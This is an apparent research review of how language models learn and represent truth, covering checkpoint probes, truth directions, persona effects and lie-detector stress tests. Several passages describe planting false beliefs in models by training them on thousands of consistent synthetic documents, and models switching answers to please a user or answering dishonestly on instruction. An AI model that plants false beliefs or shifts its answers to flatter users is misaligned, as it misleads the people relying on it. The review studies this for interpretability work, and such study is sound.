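Coherent errors could even increase a model's incentive to represent the difference between a true rule and a false one. Suppose a worked solution uses the same false rule at two steps. Before the first step, the best prediction gives the true and false results equal probability. After that step, the model can predict the second accurately only if it recognizes which rule the solution is using. Recognizing the false rule would therefore lower its loss at the second step, even though it showed no preference at the first. But the model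 would only be distinguishing between two rules, and the training text would not determine which was true.

The corpora also don't test the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Krestnikov did not group right and wrong solutions into separate reliable and unreliable documents, so whether one solution was right gave the model no useful evidence about the next. The model's lack of preference for truth over coherent falsehood therefore doesn't count against the results from Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer, which was trained on text where falsehoods came in pairs.

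Direct answers can also be a poor guide to how a model uses a claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, the false training raised choices based on the planted answers by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The false training also shifted the models' choices in the game towards the planted answer for some facts that they still answered correctly when asked directly.

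A model's existing expectations can help identify new falsehoods, but only about subjects it knows. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) scores each incoming claim by how strongly it conflicts with what the model already expects. The score distinguished lies about known facts from true new facts with an AUC of 0.83. For lies about invented people, the AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A check against memory would produce both results. When the score was used as a filter, the model later repeated only a fifth to a third as many lies about known facts, but the filter also held back 30% of the true new claims.

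## What happens to truth during the pretraining of large models

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose how often falsehoods appeared and what they looked like. Nobody controls this in web text, but researchers can still study how models trained on it develop, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Testing these checkpoints can show when a model learns facts, when truth can be read from its hidden states, and whether its answers become more truthful as its loss falls.

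### Facts and truth signals in Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model that EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. Each input contained four statements from CounterFact, and the first three were either all true or all false. The researchers recorded how often the model's top prediction correctly completed the last statement. They also measured the entropy of the model's predicted distribution, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more words, and subtracted the entropy after true statements from the entropy after false ones. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the hidden states whether the first three statements were true or false.

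| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 130,000 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The small transformer memorized its facts first and developed a truth signal much later. Pythia shows a weak version of this order late in training. Between step 80,000 and the end, the share of facts it completed rose by only 6%, while the entropy gap grew by 24%. But Pythia had no long early period in which it knew facts and ignored false context. At step 3,000 it had learned just over a quarter of the facts it would eventually know, and the entropy gap had already reached two fifths of its final size.

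Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a large model keeps encountering new facts. If the model learned different facts at different times, and became able to check each one some time after learning it, the averages would rise together even though every fact went through two phases. The averages can't show whether this happened.

The mechanism also seems to differ in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers found no evidence that normalization separated true from false, and the signal built up gradually over many layers.

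Small changes in the probe scores mean little. An untrained model should score about 0.5, so the 0.38 at step 0 suggests that the scores are quite noisy. The dip at step 130,000 may also be noise.

### How much of the signal comes from training

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested an untrained network more directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its hidden states to separate true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the pretrained weights, all four probes scored 1.0. The probes therefore can't construct a truth direction from the words alone, and depend on something the model learned in training. The comparison can't show whether that is knowledge of the facts or familiarity with certain word combinations, because a random network has neither.

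Truth also becomes easier for probes to detect over most of pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs of true and false statements from Wikidata that differ only in the answer. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false one that names the Marine Corps instead. Each false answer is true of someone else, so the answer alone reveals little about whether a statement is true. The table shows the AUC of linear probes trained on a million labelled statements.

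| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| End of the first, main stage of pretraining | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Released base model | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The scores combine progress in learning facts with progress in representing truth. A model can't detect a swapped answer if it never learned the right one, so the AUC would rise as the model learned more facts even if its way of representing truth stayed the same. Separating the two would require testing each checkpoint only on facts it had already learned.

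An earlier study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found a different time course. It used linear probes trained on 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA. The probes' accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. One possible reason is that some TruthfulQA answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions, and a model can learn to recognize wording long before it has learned most facts.

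Qian and colleagues added the direction they had found halfway through pretraining to the hidden states of the finished chat model, and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73%. A direction taken from the chat model itself raised the share to 70%. Whatever the earlier direction represents had evidently survived the later training.

### Recalling a fact and verifying it

To find out whether a model learns a fact before it can check it, researchers have to follow individual facts through training. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, across 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They tested each fact in six ways, including sentence completion, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false judgements.

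One study tested whether a model stores each fact once for all purposes. If it does, a fact it can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has mastered. The study counted a format as mastered once the model reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts in it. In 48% of the 1,031 cases that could be tested, the fact did not appear in the second format by the expected checkpoint. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50%.

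The ability to judge statements emerged late in training. By then, the model could judge between 76% and 94% of the facts it had already learned to produce, depending on the format in which it had produced them. A check against memory requires the model to learn to produce facts before it can judge them, as happened here. But this is weak evidence for such a check, because the model also had to learn how true-or-false questions work, and that alone could explain the delay. A model might respond to false statements in ordinary text well before it can answer questions about them.

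Elhelo and colleagues also searched several fully trained models for small sets of components that a model needs for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, disabling the set for a country's official language in a given format lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in that format and by at most 8% in any other. The components for judging statements were the hardest to isolate from those for other formats. This may be because judging a statement partly reuses the components for recalling the fact, but the components for multiple-choice questions were also hard to isolate.

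### False sentences before a question

A model that infers truthfulness from context should be less likely to complete a sentence correctly when the preceding sentences are false. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with statements about the languages people speak. The correct language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, a difference of 2.2 bits in loss. Some of this difference may arise because the true sentences made the model more accurate than it would be with no context.

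The drop is much larger than the clustering measured in real text would justify. In the Wikipedia introductions, one negated event only about doubled the small chance that another event was negated. Two blatant errors in a row are stronger evidence than one negated event, but the size of the drop is still a reason to look for another cause.

Language models also continue whatever patterns they find in their context. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models correct or incorrect worked examples and decoded predictions from the intermediate layers. Both kinds of example led to similar predictions in the early layers. After a certain layer, the predictions diverged sharply, and accuracy with incorrect examples kept falling. This seemed to be partly caused by attention components in the late layers that copy false information from the earlier examples. Disabling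 these components reduced the effect.

Copying from earlier sentences could produce the Llama result even if the model never checks whether they are true. Suppose the last sentence and an earlier one are about people with similar French names. In a true context the earlier sentence probably ends in "French", so copying its answer helps, but in a false context it might end in "Russian", and copying hurts.

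The model might instead detect that the answers in this passage don't fit their subjects. This explanation does involve a truth check, because the model has to compare the answers with facts it has learned. But it could have learned to make such comparisons as part of learning to detect patterns in general, even if falsehoods didn't cluster in its training text. Putting false sentences about capitals before a question about languages would help to distinguish the explanations, because an answer copied from those sentences would be a capital rather than a language.

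The second half of the Llama experiment is harder to explain by copying alone. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements at layer 11, multiplied it by three and added it to every hidden state in that layer. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

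The added vector was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the correct language for each one. It must have changed how the model used information it already had. It may have made the model rely more on stored facts, or it may have weakened the copying in later layers, in which case both explanations would be partly right. The experiment shows that this direction can affect factual predictions, but not that the model learned it because false statements cluster in its training text.

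### What is true and what sounds true

The false statements in CounterFact are mostly easy to reject, because few people would write them. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used claims whose truth conflicts with how they sound. Their prompts began with labelled examples that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then had to label a less obvious claim, drawn either from a set of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or from a set of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

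A model could label claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true, and the examples in the prompt fit both rules equally well. The test therefore measures which rule the model tends to use.

In OLMo 3, this inclination came and went during training, with checkpoints repeatedly switching between following truth and following plausibility while the training loss stayed smooth. The same happened in Apertus, another open family of models. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in several other tests. The clearest example is an arithmetic test in which the answers to the examples run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model can either continue the sequence or do the sum. OLMo 3 32B got 81% of the sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

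They ruled out several simple explanations:

- Performance on ten standard datasets was stable over the same period, so the checkpoints were not just generally erratic.
- The switching remained when they measured the probabilities of the right and wrong labels instead of counting correct answers, so it doesn't come from small changes around a cut-off.
- One further training step barely changed the results, even with a large step size, so each checkpoint's behaviour is locally stable.
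- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching in the arithmetic test but did not remove it.

The truth test still has a problem, because the right label is always "true" for a surprising truth and always "false" for a misconception. A checkpoint that became more inclined to answer "true" to everything would do better on the first set and worse on the second, without any change in how it handled truth. Only checkpoints that improve or decline on both sets together clearly show a switch between truth and plausibility. Across their tests, Wen and colleagues found that a checkpoint's results on one dataset were usually only weakly correlated with its results on another, although the correlation was higher in larger models.

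Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, so general methods compete for it with shallow ones learned early. The text in each stretch of training may then determine which method the model uses. They tested this on the arithmetic task by training a checkpoint further on selected parts of the original data. Text from stretches that had favoured doing the sum kept the model doing the sum, and text from stretches that had favoured continuing the sequence had the opposite effect. With randomly chosen text, the model kept switching between the two. This supports the part of the explanation about data, but they describe the experiment as preliminary and did not repeat it for truth.

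Loss can fall smoothly through all this because truth and plausibility lead to the same prediction on almost every token. Suppose they differ on one token in 10,000, and that following plausibility adds two bits of loss there. Switching from one to the other would change the average loss by 0.0002 bits per token, too little to notice on a training curve. Lowering loss can in principle favour truth over plausibility, but the pressure is so weak that a model can switch between them in either direction while its loss continues to fall.

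### Factual errors as loss falls

Ordinary factual errors don't decline steadily either. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) followed 11 checkpoints of Baichuan 2 7B, from 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. The rate of false statements went up and down, declining overall in science and biomedicine but not in finance or education. *Hallucination Detox* (2024) found similar swings across Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and some models answered questions most accurately before their final checkpoint.

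The kind of error also changes. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself when listing facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training. Later checkpoints repeated themselves less and made up more items. A model that predicts text well has learned what sort of item belongs next in a list, so it can produce a plausible one when it hasn't learned a correct one.

A model could still signal such guesses by giving them low probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pretraining should produce this kind of calibration, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The argument assumes that the model can tell from the question alone how its probability will be divided among possible answers, and it applies to questions like those in the training text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that a model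 trained on biographies began during training to predict wrong details with high confidence about people who never appeared in the training text. These predictions don't raise the training loss, which is computed only on text the model sees.

Popular misconceptions are the clearest case where a language model's loss can fall without its answers becoming more truthful. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, including the 6.9B model, at eight points in training. Accuracy on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell as training went on, and fell faster in larger models.

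Over the same training run, Pythia-6.9B became better at completing CounterFact statements, and a probe became better at distinguishing true contexts from false ones. These trends are compatible if the model was learning which answers are most common in its training text. The most common answer is usually right for the people and places in CounterFact, but often wrong for the superstitions in TruthfulQA.

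## Whether probes of trained models find truth or something correlated with it

Pythia's growing ability to distinguish true contexts from false ones may have come from learning which statements people commonly make. The same doubt applies to most probes, because in most test sets the true statements are also more probable and more widely believed than the false ones. Researchers test what a probe measures by building sets of statements in which truth does not coincide with another property, such as probability, and checking which of the two the probe's scores match.

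### Probable text

Marks and Tegmark tested the simplest alternative explanation, that probes detect how probable text is rather than whether it is true. They trained a probe on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text to tell whether each ended in LLaMA-13B's most probable token or its 100th most probable. The probe did well at separating true from false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than guessing on datasets where the correlation is negative. Probability therefore can't explain the success of probes that work on both kinds of dataset.

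Probability is harder to rule out as the explanation in the intervention experiments. On a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for full effect, the direction taken from probable text scored 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 0.77 for a direction taken from true and false statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why a direction that classifies truth so poorly had such a large effect. This may be partly because they measured the effect on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide. An intervention that works on such statements doesn't show whether the model was using truth or probability.

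von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reversed the usual relation between truth and probability in chat models. Their prompts contained questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded those answers, which made the model more likely to answer the next question wrongly too. A truth probe should still give the right answer the higher score. They built two similar tests for other rivals:

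- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in a certain format, and only the wrong answer follows it.

A fourth test used 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with about 100 questions each. The researchers put the same persona prompt before both the model's ordinary, truthful answer and the persona's false answer, so the probes could not use the prompt to tell the answers apart. The table shows the AUC of six probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

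| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Persona answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| The same statements as a chat assistant's replies | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
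| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two probes trained only on true and false statements passed the likelihood test almost perfectly, so they were not simply measuring probability. The probe in the third row failed, but its training data contained only true statements. The labels marked whether the model had received an honest or a dishonest instruction, so the training did not require the probe to separate truth from falsehood.

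### Correct answers and compliant answers

The compliance test was much harder. One question asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)" above "[11]", even though only "[11]" uses the requested brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to give the wrong sum the higher score. The exception scored 0.00 on the persona-belief test, so it was no better as a measure of truth.

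This is surprising for the plain-text probe, whose training statements came with no instructions to follow. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the chat model's later training is responsible. Because the model is trained to be honest at that stage, a false answer also breaks a rule, and the hidden states may represent both kinds of violation similarly. The probe may instead detect a broader property, whether a reply is what the context calls for. A wrong sum and a right sum in the wrong brackets would both lack this property. Such a feature could help predict many texts that have nothing to do with facts, so its existence would be weak evidence of an incentive to represent truth. The researchers tested only chat models, so their results can't show whether the link between truth and compliance already existed after pretraining.

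The probe in the last row of the table avoided the problem because its training data included questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer. The model then put more than 99% of the probability on the wrong answer, while the labels still followed the facts. The probe's perfect scores on the first three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from these alternatives. Its score of 0.98 on the persona answers is more informative, because it was trained only on city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols but worked on questions about the moon landing and the motion of the planets. This is good evidence for a truth direction that doesn't depend on probability or compliance.

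However, it doesn't separate truth from accepted opinion, because the researchers kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, and most people who have heard of the moon landing, for example, accept that it happened. There may also be rival explanations that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.17 on the persona answers.

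### The word "not"

A probe can also learn a narrow feature that tracks truth in one kind of sentence but not in another. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that the early truth probes failed on negated statements, even when their training data included negations. A probe that had learned only which words go together would also fail this way.

Marks and Tegmark described how such a feature could combine with truth. Let $t$ be a truth direction and $a$ a direction for close association. In affirmative statements the two rise together, so a probe finds roughly $t+a$. In negated statements association points the wrong way, so a probe finds roughly $t-a$. How far these two directions agree depends on

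$$(t+a)\cdot(t-a) = \lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

If association is the stronger signal, the product is negative and the directions are largely opposed. If the two signals are equally strong, the directions are at right angles, and if truth is stronger, they roughly agree. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposed in the early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in the later layers.

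*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how truth directions change across every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse explained more after that.

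The early failures on negation show that a probe can score almost perfectly on its own dataset while measuring something other than truth. Models may still have a general truth direction, because the failures could result from probing too early a layer or training the probe on too narrow a set of sentences.

### Arithmetic, counting and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether one direction covers both facts and calculations. A probe trained on sums with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUC of 0.96 across three sets of statements, which were city statements, their negations and pairs of city statements joined by "and". Probability can't explain this result. False negations tend to be more probable than true ones, so a probe that tracked probability should score below 0.5 on the negations. Its average then could not exceed 0.83, even with perfect scores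 on the other two sets.

Probes trained on simpler statements transfer poorly to statements that require the model to keep track of intermediate results. Probes trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57, close to guessing, on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. With two cities, a model can check each one separately without counting. The longer lists use the same facts about cities, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. This suggests the shared direction depends on comparing a statement with an answer the model can retrieve or compute in one step. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

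Instructions also change the direction that probes find. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the probes for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for the same statements without the question. But probes transferred better between subjects, and the one trained on single-operation sums now separated true from false city statements perfectly. A model seems to represent truth more uniformly when it is asked to judge a statement than when it only processes the statement. Pretraining text mostly presents statements without such a request, so probes trained with one are less informative about what ordinary prediction requires.

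### A shared direction or a combination of local ones

Narrow training data is a problem outside these simple sentences too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on other TruthfulQA questions but 54% on eight other datasets. When they trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on tasks left out of training rose to about 70%. About ten examples from each dataset were enough, so variety mattered much more than quantity. The improvement suggests that the probe found something common to many tasks, but the style of the false answers may have helped it, since language models wrote many of them.

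In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have many truth directions, ranging from general to local. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one kind alone worked well on the others, which is evidence that they share a direction.

That direction transfers to fiction, where a sentence such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" agrees with a book rather than with the world. If the same direction marks both this sentence and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true, it probably tracks agreement with what the model has learned from text, since a check against memory would mark both as true.

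The probes did poorly on two other datasets. In one, the model answered a science question, then was asked the same question by a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own, and the probes could barely tell them apart, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements now went against what the user expected, and the researchers labelled them as lies.

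A probe of literal truth should score close to 0 on this last dataset, because the labels are reversed. The score was again about 0.55, so the probes tracked neither the facts nor the user's expectations. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including the reversed one, so it must have ranked true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts and below them after the dishonest prompt. It can't have been measuring literal truth, and is better described as measuring honesty, in the sense of doing what the user expects. The best probe in the stress test learned the opposite rule, because its labels matched the facts even when the prompt called for wrong answers. The hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B evidently contain enough information for either rule, and the labels determine which one a probe learns.

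Joint training has another weakness as evidence for a single truth feature. Suppose that truth about geography varies along one axis and truth about ethics along another, unrelated one. A probe that adds the two axes will classify statements about both subjects perfectly, so it will look general even though it only combines two subject-specific signals.

Ying and colleagues found signs of this when they pushed hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B along various directions. They measured the change in the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this value by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that general directions may be sums of local ones, and that the model uses only the local ones. However, the effects are small, and the general direction also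 included information about giving in to users, which may have worked against accuracy.

Large angles between probes, meanwhile, are poor evidence that models have separate truth features. The usual measure of the angle counts every dimension equally, although the data may hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by the covariance of the test data, $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

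For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.998, and the probes classify nearly every statement alike. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

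The evidence for a shared signal is therefore strongest where a probe succeeds on a kind of statement it was not trained on, as with the five kinds of truth, or arithmetic and cities. There is also solid evidence for local cues. After the researchers removed the general directions, the remaining ones still classified their own kind of statement accurately but did no better than chance on the rest. Under the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, a shared signal should form because an error about one subject should make a model treat claims about another as less likely to be true. Local signals can form for a simpler reason, since a model has to learn where cities are to predict the ends of sentences about them.

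### Context and speaker

A truth probe's score for an answer can also depend on the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama 2 7B school science questions and proposed answers, with or without premises, and probed the model's representation of each answer. A probe trained without premises scored answers 0.50 on average when no premises were present, 0.78 when premises supported the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted it. The probe therefore measured something closer to whether the answer was true given the context than to a fixed judgement about the answer.

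Some of this sensitivity has nothing to do with meaning. An unrelated premise changed the score about 90% as much as a relevant one, and premises made of random characters changed it just as much as relevant ones. A model that expected true sentences to follow true sentences could have a reason to respond to an unrelated true premise, but not to random characters. Much of the effect must therefore come from something else. Training the probe with premises present roughly halved both errors.

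Schouten and colleagues then changed the representation of the premises in Llama 2 13B. Moving it towards "false" lowered the scores of answers that followed from the premises, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of answers that contradicted them. So the model's representation of whether one sentence was true affected how it evaluated a later, related sentence. The experiment didn't test whether the change also lowered the scores of unrelated claims, as it would if it made the model represent the whole passage as unreliable.

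If a truth direction represents the speaker's beliefs, as one version of the persona hypothesis suggests, a statement's score along it should change when the model plays a character who believes otherwise. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. They compared falsehoods that the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They calibrated the probes so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1.

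| How the researchers changed the model | Rise in the truth reading | Share of these falsehoods it defended |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training on narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% |

The first two rows concern the persona's false beliefs, and the last concerns false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The share defended is how often the model stood by a false claim after being challenged.

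Simple role-play changed the model's output much more than the probe's truth scores. After the training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs still scored well below truths accepted in the same period (0.43 against 0.86). Describing the character in the prompt also barely changed the scores. The probe therefore wasn't simply measuring what the current speaker would say. The persona did have a small selective effect, in that the character's own falsehoods lost less of their score than the matched falsehoods did.

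A score of 0.43 is high for statements that are plainly false today, and only 0.05 of that came from training. The score may be high because these claims appear as fact in old books. However, matched falsehoods that the character would have rejected scored similarly, so obscure or technical falsehoods may be harder for the model to detect.

The harmful data, a known cause of broad misbehaviour, produced a much larger change, even though it had nothing to do with history. Scores for neutral statements hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already has, while this training partly changes the model's view of the world. The probes might also respond to something other than belief, such as how likely the changed model is to make a statement. But the scores had some connection with behaviour. The model defended about 7% of the historical personas'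 low-scoring claims and 27% of their high-scoring ones.

### Falsehoods planted by consistent documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that treat a falsehood as established, whereas role-play asks a model to speak as though something were true. For each falsehood, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true and had a language model turn this into 40,000 articles, textbook chapters and other documents. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict all of it. The false claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer rejecting a move in 2022, to gravity following an inverse cube law.

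The researchers then trained a probe on 200 unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the planted falsehoods. For all but the most absurd, the probe now mostly classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The model also used the falsehoods in other tasks. For instance, after training on documents about baking cakes at 450°F, it used that temperature when writing code for an oven.

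No one told the model that the documents were true, and it was trained only to predict them. Training on text that consistently supported a claim was enough to move the claim to the true side of an existing truth direction. Where a claim falls along that direction therefore depends on what the model has learned from text, whether or not the text is accurate. This fits the finding that small models trained on contradictory mathematics had no general preference for the truth over a consistent false rule.

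The experiment can't show that consistency was the cause, because each falsehood also appeared many thousands of times. Training on documents that repeated the claim just as often but contradicted one another about the details would separate the effect of consistency from that of repetition. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents affected the model's behaviour more than paraphrases of a single description, so repetition isn't the only factor. The most absurd claims failed, which suggests that agreement with the rest of the model's knowledge also matters. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

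The experiment also does not explain how the truth direction formed. The model already separated true from false statements before this training, and training on the documents changed only where certain claims fell along that direction. Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis is about how the separation arises.

A system prompt that argued for a falsehood could also reverse the probe's classification, although the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Role-play had only a small effect, but the persona prompts described a speaker, while these prompts gave reasons to accept a particular claim. Together with the effect of premises, this suggests that the probe's output depends more on information about a claim than on who is speaking.

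In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find the false ones, testing each probe on a fact it had not seen. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have kept a record of the truth. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probes used this difference.

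### What changes after pretraining

Most of the models in these studies had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A truth direction found in such a model is evidence about pretraining only if it existed before post-training.

For simple facts, the pretrained model's truth direction largely survived post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after post-training. On six sets of statements, probes trained on the pretrained Llama classified the post-trained model's hidden states about as well as probes trained on that model itself, with differences of less than four percentage points. The pretrained model's truth direction was also about as effective at changing the post-trained model's true-or-false answers. The refusal direction, however,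 did not transfer well. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. This suggests that the method can detect changes where they occur.

The study's design may exaggerate the similarity. Du and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE", so their direction may partly represent the word the model is about to produce, which would be the same in both versions.

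Post-training does change other aspects of the truth representation. Ying and colleagues found that in pretrained Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truths were moderately good at detecting answers changed to please a user, with an AUC of 0.74. After post-training, the AUC fell to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Schouten and colleagues found that after instruction training, the later layers of an OLMo model depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment.

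Further training can also rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original (1 would mean no change) after training on harmful data, and 0.40 after the intensive character training. Probes trained on the original model can therefore give misleading readings on a modified one, so the researchers trained new probes for each modified model.

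Even a probe of a model that has only been pretrained can't show why a truth direction formed. Pretraining could reward checking claims because errors cluster in documents, or it could reward learning facts, with a truth direction as a by-product. Most of these probes use the hidden state at the end of a statement, where true and false statements could separate under either account. The accounts differ on whether information about the statement's truth reaches the positions where the model predicts later, unrelated claims, and whether it improves those predictions. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, a truth direction could form with or without an incentive to represent truth, and distinguishing the two cases required knowing the training data.
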